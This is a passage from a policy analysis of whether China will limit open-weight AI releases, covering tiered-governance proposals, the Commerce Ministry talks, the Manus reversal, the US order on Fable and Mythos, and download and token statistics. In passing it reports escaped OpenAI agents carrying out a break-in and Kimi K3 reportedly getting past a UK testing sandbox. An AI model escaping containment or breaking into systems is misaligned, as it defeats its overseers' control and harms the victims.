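Several Chinese legal scholars want a more systematic approach called tiered governance (分级管理), under which the rules grow stricter with a model's assessed risk. Cheung and Wang name three prominent advocates: Zhang Huibin of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law. Outside China, Özcan and colleagues also recommend a tiered approach, having found that developers and governments share no standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly.

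Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed specific limits at the court's roundtable in May 2026. Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would only have to file it with a regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face substantive export controls. Developers would in principle keep core technology that bears on national security closed, or open it only within strict limits.

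For a model in Chen's top tier, this would rule out public downloads. Cheung and Wang expect Beijing to confine the most sensitive models to domestic use. The developer could presumably still sell access through an API, or install the weights for selected banks, ministries and military users. These users value open models because they can run them offline on classified data. Every extra holder would make a leak more likely, so "domestic use" would have to mean keeping the weights on guarded servers. Limiting downloads to Chinese users wouldn't be enough, since any of them could pass the file on.

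Huang Li, whose research has support from a major state social science grant, goes further and proposes a negative list. Developers could not publish a model if people could use its weights to work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The weapons criterion is narrow, but the vulnerability criterion is extremely broad because finding flaws in code is part of programming well. A strict official could use it to ban most of the strong coding models that Chinese companies have already released.

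Chen's top tier, "core technology bearing on national security," is as ambiguous about motive as the word *anquan*. That description could fit a model that helps terrorists or one that gives China a lead over the United States.

It is hard to judge how much official backing the scholars have. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a state television commentary account, was explaining the logic of tiers to ordinary readers, which suggests that someone in the system liked the idea. Five months after the roundtable, two ministries proposed export controls on AI weights. But Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that academic debates about AI governance seemed to have limited influence on policy, and that the Cyberspace Administration had been in no hurry to write new binding law.

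According to Cheung and Wang, tiered governance had not entered legislation by August 2026. Zhou led the drafting of a Model Law on Artificial Intelligence, but it is an expert proposal that came out of a research project, and China's legislature didn't ask for it.

### What the tolerated releases prove

The main objection to the threshold argument is Webster's inference that officials can't have seen an unacceptable risk in DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, because they let the companies publish all three.

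A senior machine-learning engineer at Zhipu gave Cheung and Wang one explanation, which again depends on the cost of hardware. The engineer said that few people can run the largest Chinese models at a scale that would threaten national security, and that the United States can but has stronger models of its own. The engineer works for a company that benefits from open releases, and the explanation holds only while large models are expensive to run. It also doesn't account for criminals who could do a lot of damage with a few rented machines.

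Open models have defensive uses too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 break-in by escaped OpenAI agents, because American models with tighter restrictions had proved less useful. An official could reasonably conclude from this that releasing GLM-5.2 had done some good.

Or perhaps officials didn't know what they were allowing. Moonshot uploaded K3's weights on 27 July, and researchers said that the model got past a UK government testing sandbox in August. That result came too late to affect the release.

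People who expect a limit can reply to Webster that Beijing's tolerance of models below its threshold is weak evidence of how it would treat a model above it. If officials would act only when a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, they would still have allowed K3's release. The releases rule out only thresholds that those models crossed. Webster leaves room for this, since he goes on to ask what might change officials' minds about future models.

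The releases Beijing has tolerated are evidence against a limit ever coming, but they give no reassurance about the next model. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an observer divides the future progress of Chinese models into five steps. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing will allow releases at every step, and a 10% chance at each step that Beijing will first restrict them there. If two steps pass without a restriction, her estimate of the chance that one is still to come should fall from 50% to 37.5%, because 30 of the remaining 80 percentage points are on the last three steps. But the chance of a restriction at the very next step rises from 10% to 12.5%. The exact figures depend on her spreading the risk evenly across the steps, which she might have no good reason to do.

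After every release, however dangerous the model, supporters of this view can reply that it was still below the threshold that would force a limit. If they name that threshold only in hindsight, always just above the latest model, no event could prove them wrong. Treating every delayed model as a secret ban would also make their claim impossible to disprove.

To make a testable claim, proponents of the threshold argument would have to say in advance which capability matters, who would measure it and how soon Beijing would respond. Huang's criterion on software vulnerabilities is specific enough to test, but the prediction has already failed, since Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November despite its strong cyber abilities. The prediction that Beijing would act on biological weapons has yet to be settled. It would be wrong, at least about pathogens, if credible tests showed a Chinese model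 giving untrained people substantial help in making a pathogen, regulators had the results before release, the company published the weights anyway without any penalty, and other companies then did the same.

The London statement gives a nearer date for cyberattacks, April 2027. If low-skilled groups have some state-level methods by then, and Chinese companies are still freely publishing models that supply them, it will be hard to argue that this danger is what would make Beijing act. An earlier restriction wouldn't settle the question unless there were some sign that officials feared what the model could do, rather than simply not wanting to give it away.

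## The case that limits will come to keep technology at home

Some analysts expect Beijing to restrict weights because they are valuable, whether or not they are dangerous. In this view, a frontier model is like rare-earth processing or battery chemistry, which China already guards. Chinese companies built it at great expense, rivals want it, and the state has no reason to let them have it for free. Officials would cite safety and might partly mean it, but they would hold back even a harmless model if it gave China a large enough advantage.

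Tan makes this argument most clearly, calling limits on overseas access "the logical extension of a strategy years in the making". Under Xi, the leadership has come to treat technology as central to national strength and AI as a national resource. Tan points to rules from the summer of 2026 that let Beijing unwind completed deals and block transfers of sensitive technology, and to a new channel for reporting companies that evade export controls by shipping through third countries. Tan also cites an Australian index that puts China ahead in high-impact research in 69 of 74 critical technologies. The index helps explain Beijing's confidence, but it measures published research, and Chinese companies are still behind in language models.

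Other analysts partly agree. In *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, Hsiao (2026) writes that China and the United States increasingly regard top models as strategic assets. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that the October draft targets AI, solar power and biotech because China has a growing edge in all three. In *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) forecasts that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Either safety concerns or a wish to keep technology at home could lead to that outcome.

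### The Commerce Ministry's talks

The best evidence that officials were considering limits before October is the Reuters story about MOFCOM's meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, which The Straits Times published as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Three people familiar with the matter said the talks had taken place over the previous month and also covered the companies' unreleased models. Officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planner, attended too.

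The two ideas that sound most like protecting an asset have the weakest sourcing. Two people said that the participants discussed limits on both closed and more open models, but only one described the proposal to treat leaks as national security offences. The same person said that officials raised the possibility of new restrictions on who can fund Chinese AI start-ups.

Reuters couldn't find out how the limits would work. Two sources said officials were still discussing the scope and might apply the limits only to future models. It was unclear when or whether the limits would take effect. The ministry, the planner and the companies didn't respond to questions. Reuters looked for hints in the legal scholars' roundtable in May, but none of its three sources attributed the scholars' proposals to the officials.

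A company can limit a closed model by turning away foreign customers. For an open model, Webster suggests in *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, his Transpacifica newsletter's response to the story, that the developer could withhold its most advanced version or train the model to be less capable in some respects before publishing it. The proposal on leaks would protect closed models and unpublished training methods, but it has little bearing on either option for open models because nobody can leak weights that are already public.

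Webster found the story suggestive but "not at all conclusive". He wrote that Beijing could decide that open releases were too risky or that they undermined national competitiveness, and that talks like these would be a sensible first step in either case.

Later in July the Financial Times reported that the talks also covered chips. According to the Trivium China Podcast's summary of the report, regulators were considering limits on sending training data and model weights abroad, and had discussed stopping offshore firms from manufacturing chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance. This strengthens the strategic-asset argument. Training data might contain state secrets, and weights can be dangerous, but a chip design can't help anyone make a pathogen or break into a bank, so a ministry that wants to keep chip designs at home is at least partly protecting the technology itself.

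### Manus

Beijing had already shown that it would make sacrifices to stop AI technology from leaving China. It reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, an agent developer that had moved from China to Singapore after a funding round led by an American venture capital firm. Meta had announced the purchase, for more than $2 billion, in December 2025.

Several Chinese regulators began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus in January, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, and in March the authorities barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country. In April the state planner ordered the parties to cancel the completed purchase. The Indian Express' *Why China blocked Meta’s $2-bn deal for Manus AI* reports that the one-paragraph order gave no reasons. Beijing had earlier asked the companies to restore Manus's Chinese assets to their original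 state and remove any data or technology already transferred to Meta. In August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again and warned that some users might lose their data, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports.

The order gave no reason, but most of the evidence suggests that Beijing wanted to keep technology at home. The Global Times asked in an editorial whether the sale could harm China's "industrial security and development interests", given that Manus had done its early research in China. Someone briefed on the planner's thinking told the Financial Times that it wanted to deter similar deals and gain leverage before a summit between Xi and Donald Trump. Duncan Clark, who chairs the consultancy BDA China, described the lesson for founders in International Business Times UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*: "if you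 start in China, you stay in China." Beijing also reportedly began requiring approval for American investment in Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance. Sources told Reuters that it was investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws.

None of these accounts describes Manus's agent as dangerous, and some observers doubted that its technology was unique. Beijing was willing to reverse a finished deal between two companies based outside mainland China because of who would own the product, which is strong evidence that it treats AI companies as strategic assets.

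The Meta case is weaker evidence about open-weight releases. China would have lost the company, its staff and its future work to Meta. When DeepSeek publishes a model, it remains a Chinese company and its engineers stay in Hangzhou or Beijing. A government could therefore forbid the sale and still welcome open-weight releases without contradicting itself.

Schaefer told the Trivium China Podcast that the Manus deal made regulators realise they needed tools to control the outflow of advanced technology, which they had rarely had to think about when China was mostly importing it. She said regulators then began to ask what a foreign company might extract from published weights that China doesn't want to lose, but they don't really know the answer.

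### The American order on Fable and Mythos

Washington restricted a frontier model first. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released days earlier. According to the National Law Review, the letter required an export licence before Anthropic could offer either model to any foreign person anywhere. It reportedly relied on the main US export control statute and on rules against supplying foreign military intelligence. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

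The department partly reversed itself within three weeks. A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners, and Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. Mythos, which is designed for cybersecurity professionals, was still available only to approved American institutions in July.

The episode gave Beijing a precedent for treating access to a model as an export, even when the weights never leave the developer's servers. It is a less exact precedent for stopping an open release. Both models were closed, so Washington could cut off access and then restore it. An earlier American rule, from January 2025, required licences to export weights, but only those of advanced closed models. The Commerce Department stopped enforcing it that May, although the text remains in the regulations, according to the National Law Review. The leading American developers don't publish the weights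 of their best models, so, as Transpacifica notes, nobody has seen whether Washington would stop them from doing so.

Other Chinese officials shared the state security minister's fear of Mythos. Two of Reuters's sources said in July that the authorities worried Washington might use it against Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity firm 360, has said publicly that China needs its own Mythos.

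### Imitation, retaliation or the same danger

The dates suggest that Beijing did not simply copy Washington. Regulators started reviewing the Manus deal in January 2026, three months before Anthropic announced Mythos. They ordered the deal unwound in April, the scholars proposed their tiers in May, and new rules on overseas deals appeared in early June. All of this happened before the American letter of 12 June. Most of the MOFCOM talks probably took place after the letter, so it may have influenced them, but no source says that it did. Hsiao writes that Chinese curbs would "mirror" Washington's, which describes a resemblance but leaves the cause open.

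Retaliation fits the record no better as a motive. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, comes nearest to suggesting it in an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. He reads the October draft as a response to Western countries' demands for sovereignty over AI, robotics and telecoms. But Beijing has a more targeted way to retaliate. Tan describes separate lists that restrict dual-use exports to named foreign companies, including American rare-earth firms and Japanese technology firms. The limits Reuters described would apply to foreigners in general, and the draft came out while the two governments were making progress in talks on AI safety.

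The remaining possibility is that both governments saw the same danger. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) quotes Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego. He says that as the cyber and biological risks of open models approach those of Mythos, China "may make the same calculation as the US" and find the models too dangerous to release.

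In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Sheehan says developers already submit test results to the Cyberspace Administration, mostly on political content, and he expects the regulator to add cyber tests. It had just made MiniMax add safeguards against generating malicious code. If a Chinese model suddenly reached Mythos's level, Sheehan expects the government to get it first, then selected companies, and then everyone else, with the full weights eventually published. This would give the early users time to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Kevin Xu, of the newsletter Interconnected, also expects a delay while banks and public infrastructure patch their software. He thinks China may not look to the United States for ideas about regulation in this case, although the programme's host replied that Anthropic had also given access to Mythos in stages.

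Outsiders could distinguish Sheehan's forecast from the strategic-asset view by how long a restriction lasts. The delay for patching that Sheehan forecasts should end once the important systems are fixed, whereas a limit meant to preserve an advantage should last as long as the advantage does.

Most likely, Beijing was already guarding its AI industry as an asset when Mythos gave it a security reason to do more. The evidence doesn't show how much each reason mattered in the July talks.

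### Why an asset might be worth publishing

Beijing could regard models as strategic assets and still have reason to release them, since an open model may be valuable to China because other people use it. Cheung and Wang argue that open weights are part of a national strategy to hedge against American limits on computing power, support Chinese chipmakers and spread Chinese technical standards to poorer countries. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Beijing learned to control by opening up* adds that China has more leverage if it controls the foundations others build on.

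Beijing could also combine the two approaches. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* observes that an institution able to spread a resource "can also meter it". Nobody can recall weights that are already out, so Beijing could meter only the next version. The threat to withhold it works only if foreigners expect another good model, so Beijing would weaken the threat by carrying it out too often.

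China also has less to protect than the United States, because its AI models are behind. The National Law Review reports that in May 2026 US government evaluators put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, and in July they judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. Keeping such models from OpenAI or the Pentagon would deny them little, since they have better ones. Restrictions would mainly hurt foreign start-ups and researchers, whom China has been trying to win over.

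AI is an odd addition to the export catalogue. ChinaTalk observes that in recent years the list has mostly covered technologies in which China dominates world production, such as rare earths and magnets, so withholding them hurts other countries. Chinese companies do dominate in capable open models, but only because they publish them, and they would lose that lead if they stopped.

An official who wanted to protect Chinese know-how could let labs publish model weights while guarding their training methods, most of which the labs already keep private. A rival who downloads a model can't easily learn from it how its makers built it or how they would build the next one. Beijing could therefore tightly control training methods and chip designs and still allow free downloads, so the strategic-asset argument is a weaker reason to expect limits on weights than to expect limits on technology in general.

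Beijing doesn't always choose the commercially sensible option. Schaefer recalls that when Washington approved sales of Nvidia chips to China, Beijing held back purchases to promote self-sufficiency, even as its own AI companies pleaded for as many chips as they could get. She fears that officials could similarly convince themselves to keep weights at home. The chip decision is good evidence that officials will sometimes accept a competitive loss for control, but it also supported a domestic industry, while a ban on publishing weights would hurt one.

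### When the motives can't be separated

The two motives overlap most in cyber capabilities. Suppose a Chinese lab builds a model as good at breaking into computers as Mythos. Holding it back to keep criminals from using it against Chinese banks would count as a safety measure under the definition used here, but reserving it for Chinese intelligence to use against foreign banks would not. Officials could easily want both, and the order to the company would be worded the same whatever their motive.

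Fear of Mythos doesn't by itself explain why Beijing would restrict Chinese weights. The direct responses to an American model are patching Chinese software and, as Zhou proposes, building a Chinese equivalent that defenders could use to find flaws first. Once China has one, publishing it would help other attackers as well as defenders, which is a safety reason to keep it secret. Publishing it would also let Washington study what Chinese defenders can find, which is a strategic reason.

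The conditions for lifting a limit would reveal more about Beijing's motives than the official explanation. Washington let Fable back onto the market after Anthropic added safeguards, which suggests that misuse was a real concern. If Beijing approved a delayed model once its developer had removed some cyber capabilities or Chinese banks had patched their systems, that would point to safety. If it approved the same model unchanged after winning a concession on chips, that would suggest theаpproval had been held back as leverage. A limit that applied only to foreign downloads would also be hard to explain as protection against misuse, since anyone inside China could still use the model for an attack.

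## How far Chinese weights have spread and what China gains from it

China would lose something from any limit on open weights, whether officials imposed it out of fear or to protect an asset. How much it would lose depends on how widely people use Chinese models and what China gets in return. Usage is easier to measure than the gains, although the best-known usage figures cover less than they seem to.

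### Downloads

Alibaba announced in August 2026 that its Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, wrote that this had taken six months. But *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (CCPIT, 2026), from China's trade promotion council, describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms. It also gives a firmer number from Hugging Face, which counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads on its own site in 2026, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. The Hugging Face count for Qwen is already twice the one billion that National Law Review quoted in the summer.

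Other counts are much lower. *The ATOM Report* (2026) puts cumulative downloads by March 2026 at about 1.15 billion for Chinese models, almost a billion of them for Qwen, and 723 million for American models. The report covers only language models chosen as representative, so it leaves out many of the files that Hugging Face counts.

Estimates of China's share of all downloads also vary. Meinhardt and colleagues give 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly ahead of the American 15.8%. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) puts the Chinese share at 41% for the past year. The estimates cover different periods and probably use different counting methods. About half of all downloads are for models from individuals or loose groups with no clear home country, and excluding these would roughly double every country's share.

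The other Chinese families are far behind Qwen. National Law Review cites a US government finding that DeepSeek's downloads grew by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but *The ATOM Report* still puts both DeepSeek and Kimi well below Qwen. Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top five spots in global usage ranking* gives 968,000 downloads for Kimi K3, and *AI Trends 2026-07* (2026), a user-made list on Hugging Face, shows 2.77 million beside GLM-5.2. These figures are for single models on different dates, so they don't show which of the two is more popular. Early in 2026, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found limited uptake of weights from Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot.

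Download counts don't show how many people use a model. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that the site counts a download each time a person or program retrieves a model's files. A test server that fetches a model whenever it restarts can add thousands of downloads, while a bank that downloads the model once and runs it for 10,000 employees adds one. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 851,000 models, downloads also don't directly measure deployment, API use or revenue.

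Small models also account for most downloads. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters make up 83% of all-time downloads on Hugging Face, and those with more than 100 billion make up 1%, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the platform's August report. One small model that helps software search text by meaning had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, about three-quarters as many as the entire Qwen family. Qwen's lead therefore shows that developers build with Alibaba's models, but it is weak evidence of how many people run China's most capable ones.

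### Derivative models

A derivative is a modified version of a published model, such as one fine-tuned on legal documents or compressed to fit on a laptop. Hugging Face, as quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on its site, compared with 82,506 of Google's models. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, perhaps because it includes other platforms.

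National Law Review reports that Qwen is the base for roughly 40% of new derivatives on Hugging Face, but the origin of that figure is unclear. The closest sourced figure is from Meinhardt and colleagues, who used ATOM data to show that Chinese models accounted for 63% of new derivatives in September 2025, so 40% for Qwen alone is plausible.

Such percentages depend heavily on which models the total includes. Hugging Face says developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, or about 40,000. The number of public models on the site grew by about 530,000, apparently over much the same period. Qwen derivatives would then be about 8% of new models, so a 40% share makes sense only if the total leaves out most uploads, such as models that don't name a parent.

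Even a correct count includes both serious products and repackaged models. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format that helps people run models on ordinary computers, but someone who converts a file hasn't necessarily built anything with it. The count also leaves out companies that fine-tune Qwen on their own records and keep the result private.

### Tokens on OpenRouter

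OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models from different companies. It publishes how many tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) each model processes. National Law Review says Chinese models accounted for about 61% of those tokens in mid-2026, but the figure seems to be older and to cover only the ten most popular models. *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка*, a report by the Ukrainian outlet ITC.ua, gives the same percentage for a week in late February, when Chinese models processed 5.3 trillion of the top ten's 8.7 trillion tokens. The whole platform processed 12.1 trillion that week, so the Chinese models in the top ten had about 44% of the total.

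The 61% figure is close to the summer share. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, a French analysis of twelve months of OpenRouter data, found that Chinese models took a lasting lead around 19 March and reached almost two-thirds of usage in July.

Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) puts Chinese models at 53% of OpenRouter's volume for the week ending 22 November, or 111.16 trillion of 210 trillion tokens. The true share is probably higher, because the weekly country totals seem to cover only the top-ranked models. In Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, which covers 5–11 October, Chinese and American models together account for only 106 trillion of 172 trillion tokens. European models can't account for the rest, since Mistral, Europe's leading developer, had only 0.6% of the year's volume in JDN's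 analysis.

DeepSeek leads on OpenRouter. Its V4.1 Flash model processed 41 trillion tokens in that October week, nearly a quarter of the total, and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash came second with 12.2 trillion. No Qwen or Kimi model made the top five.

JDN warns that OpenRouter is far from the whole market, because many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or a large cloud provider. OpenAI never came first in the twelve months JDN studied, probably because its customers mostly use its own API. Token counts also exaggerate China's share of revenue. ITC.ua reports that MiniMax charged $1.10 per million output tokens when Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. High usage on OpenRouter shows demand for Chinese models but not necessarily for their weights, because customers send requests to somebody else's server and could use a closed Chinese model in the same way.

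### An alternative to American suppliers

Chinese developers offer foreigners capable models that nobody can cut off. These models became more attractive in June 2026, after the American order on Fable and Mythos. At the G7 summit that month, according to National Law Review, French President Macron warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would damage American AI companies as well as the economies that build on them.

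Some governments and companies have already chosen Chinese weights. Singapore's national AI programme moved its flagship model, SEA-LION, to Qwen3, and developers in the United Arab Emirates built a reasoning model called K2 Think on Qwen. Alibaba names HP and AstraZeneca as customers in its marketing. *Red Lines*, a critical study of Chinese AI for CNAS (Remler, 2026), reports that the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have incorporated models from Zhipu. For start-ups there is only a rough estimate from Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who thinks about 80% of those that use open models use Chinese ones.

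None of this proves that China has won goodwill. A start-up can choose a model because it is cheap without thinking better of China, and many of the start-up's users won't know where the model came from. Remler writes that users of the coding tools learned that the tools contained Chinese models when Chinese characters appeared in their code.

Governments that want independent AI may also see a Chinese base model as a problem. South Korea reportedly dropped the internet company Naver from its national model programme for relying on pre-trained components that weren't its own. American models still underlie more than a third of the national AI projects that start from an open model. China has gained a place in other countries' AI plans, but there is little evidence that this has improved its reputation.

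### Standards, tools and chips

A popular model can turn its maker's technical choices into defaults. A developer who picks Qwen writes software around its input format, fine-tunes it with compatible tools and chooses hardware that runs it well. The next developer finds guides and ready-made versions online, so Qwen is the easiest place to start. Outsiders do much of this work for free. Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, describes a feedback loop in which adoption leads to improvements that attract more users.

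Analysts at theCUBE Research think a model family that comes in many sizes is more likely to become a standard than a single frontier model. A developer can start with a small version on a laptop and move to a large one in a data centre without switching to another family. Qwen fits that description, and to some extent so do Tencent's models.

Open weights may also help Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia's advantage depends partly on CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its chips. Cheung and Wang explain that once a lab publishes its weights, a company such as Huawei can tune its hardware and software for that model. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says domestic products are "rapidly dismantling" Nvidia's advantage, although it still takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Remler similarly argues that if Qwen becomes the usual model to run on phones and other devices,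 Alibaba can influence chip design by deciding which manufacturers it helps.

So far, though, Chinese models have mostly spread through tools and institutions that China doesn't control. Users get them from Hugging Face, an American company, and often run them with llama.cpp, an open-source program that began in Europe. Alibaba publishes most of its models under Apache 2.0, an American open-source licence. The chip argument also applies to China's rivals. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 open models in 2026 to show off their hardware, and they can tune their chips for Qwen as easily as Huawei can.

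Zhang Huibin, one of the scholars who favour tiered governance, expects a larger effect. He argues that countries which adopt Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them, a strategy he calls "using technology to carry rules". This is plausible for technical standards, because changing tools takes work. But a hospital in Kenya can run Qwen without adopting any of China's rules on public content, and the spread of governance norms that Zhang predicts is so far more hoped for than shown.

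### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Beijing has also created an institution that could help turn the adoption of Chinese models into shared rules. In July 2026, 29 countries signed up as founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which aims to help developing countries catch up in AI. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched more than a decade ago. In both cases Beijing used a new multilateral body to offer poorer countries resources, mainly development finance through the bank and access to models through the new organisation, before Washington proposed an alternative.

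But a bank can refuse a loan, which gives governments a reason to stay on good terms with it. Non-members, including the Pentagon, can already download published weights, so joining the organisation gives a country no extra right to them. The organisation will gain leverage only from things it can withhold, such as training, computing power or engineers who help a ministry install a model.

The organisation may matter more as a place to agree on standards. Officials who have trained on Chinese models might reasonably write purchasing rules that suit those models, and 29 governments could then support similar rules elsewhere. Remler notes that Chinese guidelines already set a target of helping to shape at least 20 international standards. The organisation is too new to know whether its members will vote together, or whether they joined mainly because joining required little of them.

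### Money, talent and reach

Publishing weights doesn't earn money directly, and most licences let other companies host a model and keep the revenue. Alibaba has the clearest way to profit because it also sells cloud computing. Rai reports that Alibaba distributes Qwen through its cloud to business customers in Southeast Asia and Africa, which many of its rivals can't do. Singapore's choice of Qwen3 may bring Alibaba more customers from the region.

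Smaller companies release open weights to win attention and trust. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said in an interview that the company's flagship model was closed in 2024, but its leaders changed their minds after seeing from DeepSeek's R1 that a company could become famous by publishing a model and then earn money from its API. He also said that Zhipu had to publish its weights to enter the American market because Americans wouldn't accept a Chinese company's API. This is one manager's account, but it describes a benefit that Zhipu could not easily get from a closed model.

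Openness also lets Chinese developers reach more users with scarce computing power. In 2025 America's four biggest technology companies put at least $350 billion into AI, while their Chinese counterparts together invested less than $40 billion. When an American cloud company hosts Zhipu's GLM, the model runs on hardware that Zhipu didn't have to buy. Zhipu gains users and feedback, though the host collects the fees.

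The evidence on talent and investment is weaker. Meinhardt and colleagues report that researchers at Chinese labs see open releases as a way to earn credibility in the global AI community. That credibility probably helps the labs recruit. MiniMax's shares rose 109% on their first day of trading in Hong Kong in January 2026. But its M2.5 model didn't top OpenRouter until the following month, and investors may simply have wanted shares in a fast-growing AI company.

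Nobody yet knows how profitable open models will be. DeepSeek raised API prices for its latest flagships in mid-August and still led OpenRouter in October, so at least some customers will pay more. But Meinhardt and colleagues say it is uncertain whether these strategies are viable in the long term, and Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed to sell access to them.

### Whether adoption gives influence

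Adoption gives Beijing leverage only if it can take away something users need, and it can't take back models they have already downloaded. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that even the October proposal wouldn't automatically require foreign developers to stop using their copies. But those developers still depend on Chinese companies for new versions, bug fixes, technical help and sometimes servers.

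Users depend most on a Chinese company when it hosts the model for them. Huawei markets DeepSeek as part of its cloud service in South Africa. A customer there could lose access to the model, as Anthropic's customers did, even though its weights are open. But a customer with the staff and hardware could download the same model and run it elsewhere, which Anthropic's customers couldn't do. Huawei therefore has less leverage over its customers than a company selling a closed model.

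Remler concedes that running a model locally keeps data out of China, but argues that widespread use still creates dependence. Companies build the model into their products, train staff to use it and write code that later ends up in more sensitive systems. Replacing it would take time and money.

OpenRouter's rankings suggest that many customers can switch quickly. DeepSeek fell from the top three in the summer of 2025 to seventh place in March 2026, then rose to first by June. The American developer xAI led for three months and then dropped out of the top five. A company that has spent a year fine-tuning Qwen would find it harder to leave than these customers, who can change models by editing a line of code. But even Singapore's programme switched to Qwen3 from another model, and it could switch again.

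A model could also spread Beijing's views even if nobody threatened to withdraw it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, asked several models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations and measured how closely the answers followed the Party's talking points. It ran the models on its own machines, so any slant came from the weights rather than from filters in an app. On the Chinese-language questions, DeepSeek's R1 scored 9.3%, and an updated version four months later scored 25.7%. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored around 25% and a Qwen model around 14%, while OpenAI and Anthropic models scored between 1.4% and 3.6%.

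Remler concludes that Chinese models are becoming more aligned with the Party with each new version, but the evidence is limited to one before-and-after comparison at DeepSeek and single models from two other companies. The test shows that downloaded models contain political content, but not that this content changes users' minds, and most business software doesn't need to discuss Taiwan or Tiananmen Square. Meinhardt and colleagues add that adopters can remove the censorship fairly easily, although those who don't notice it won't try.

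The influence China has gained is therefore mostly conditional, because foreign developers would have less reason to care what Alibaba and DeepSeek do next if American or European companies released open models that were as good and as cheap. Some are trying, including Meta and Nvidia, which both released new open models in the summer of 2026.

### If only the strongest model stayed closed

If Beijing made each company keep its most capable model on its own servers but let it publish everything smaller, most downloads would continue, since models above 100 billion parameters account for so few of them. Qwen would probably remain a default, because it would still offer a range of sizes and developers could keep making derivatives. China could also keep the gains from tuning its chips, because a lab can give its weights to Huawei privately.

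OpenRouter usage might not fall much either. The three Chinese models that led in October, from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi, were all "Flash" models, the lighter and cheaper versions in their families. A developer with enough chips could also still sell access to a closed flagship through an API, at least to customers who trust a Chinese server.

Restricting the release of large open-weight models would mainly hurt companies that publish little else. The AI Wire lists Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai as releasing almost nothing below 70 billion parameters. Moonshot and Z.ai don't have a cloud business like Alibaba's to fall back on, and Z.ai's experience suggests that Americans would be reluctant to use a closed service. They could train smaller models for release, but that would take computing power they are already short of. Alibaba and Tencent, which publish models in a full range of sizes,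 would lose much less.

China would also lose some prestige. Frontier models attract attention that small ones don't; only one model is among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked on Hugging Face. China would also be less convincing as an alternative to American suppliers, because a government worried about losing access to Fable wants a model close to it in capability, not a small one. Most American open models above 100 billion parameters start from Chinese ones, so their makers would have to find another base or stay with an older version.

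How much of this China would lose depends on the gap between its closed flagship and the best model it still published. If the gap were six months, and no other country had a better open model, most foreign users would probably wait. If Beijing set a fixed capability limit and did not raise it as models improved, the limit would eventually cover the mid-sized models that people build on. China would then start to lose downloads, derivatives and its claim to set the default.

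## What the October 2026 draft export rules would do to open releases

Under Announcement 48, part of the draft export rules of October 2026, a developer would need a licence to send abroad the weights of any model with at least two trillion parameters. That threshold is fixed, so it would still apply if models of that size became common. MOFCOM and the science ministry also promise an "automatic" licence for open-source releases, but nobody outside the government knows yet how automatic approval would be in practice. The promise doesn't cover technologies that the draft would ban from export altogether, such as AI that generates malicious code.

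### What already applies

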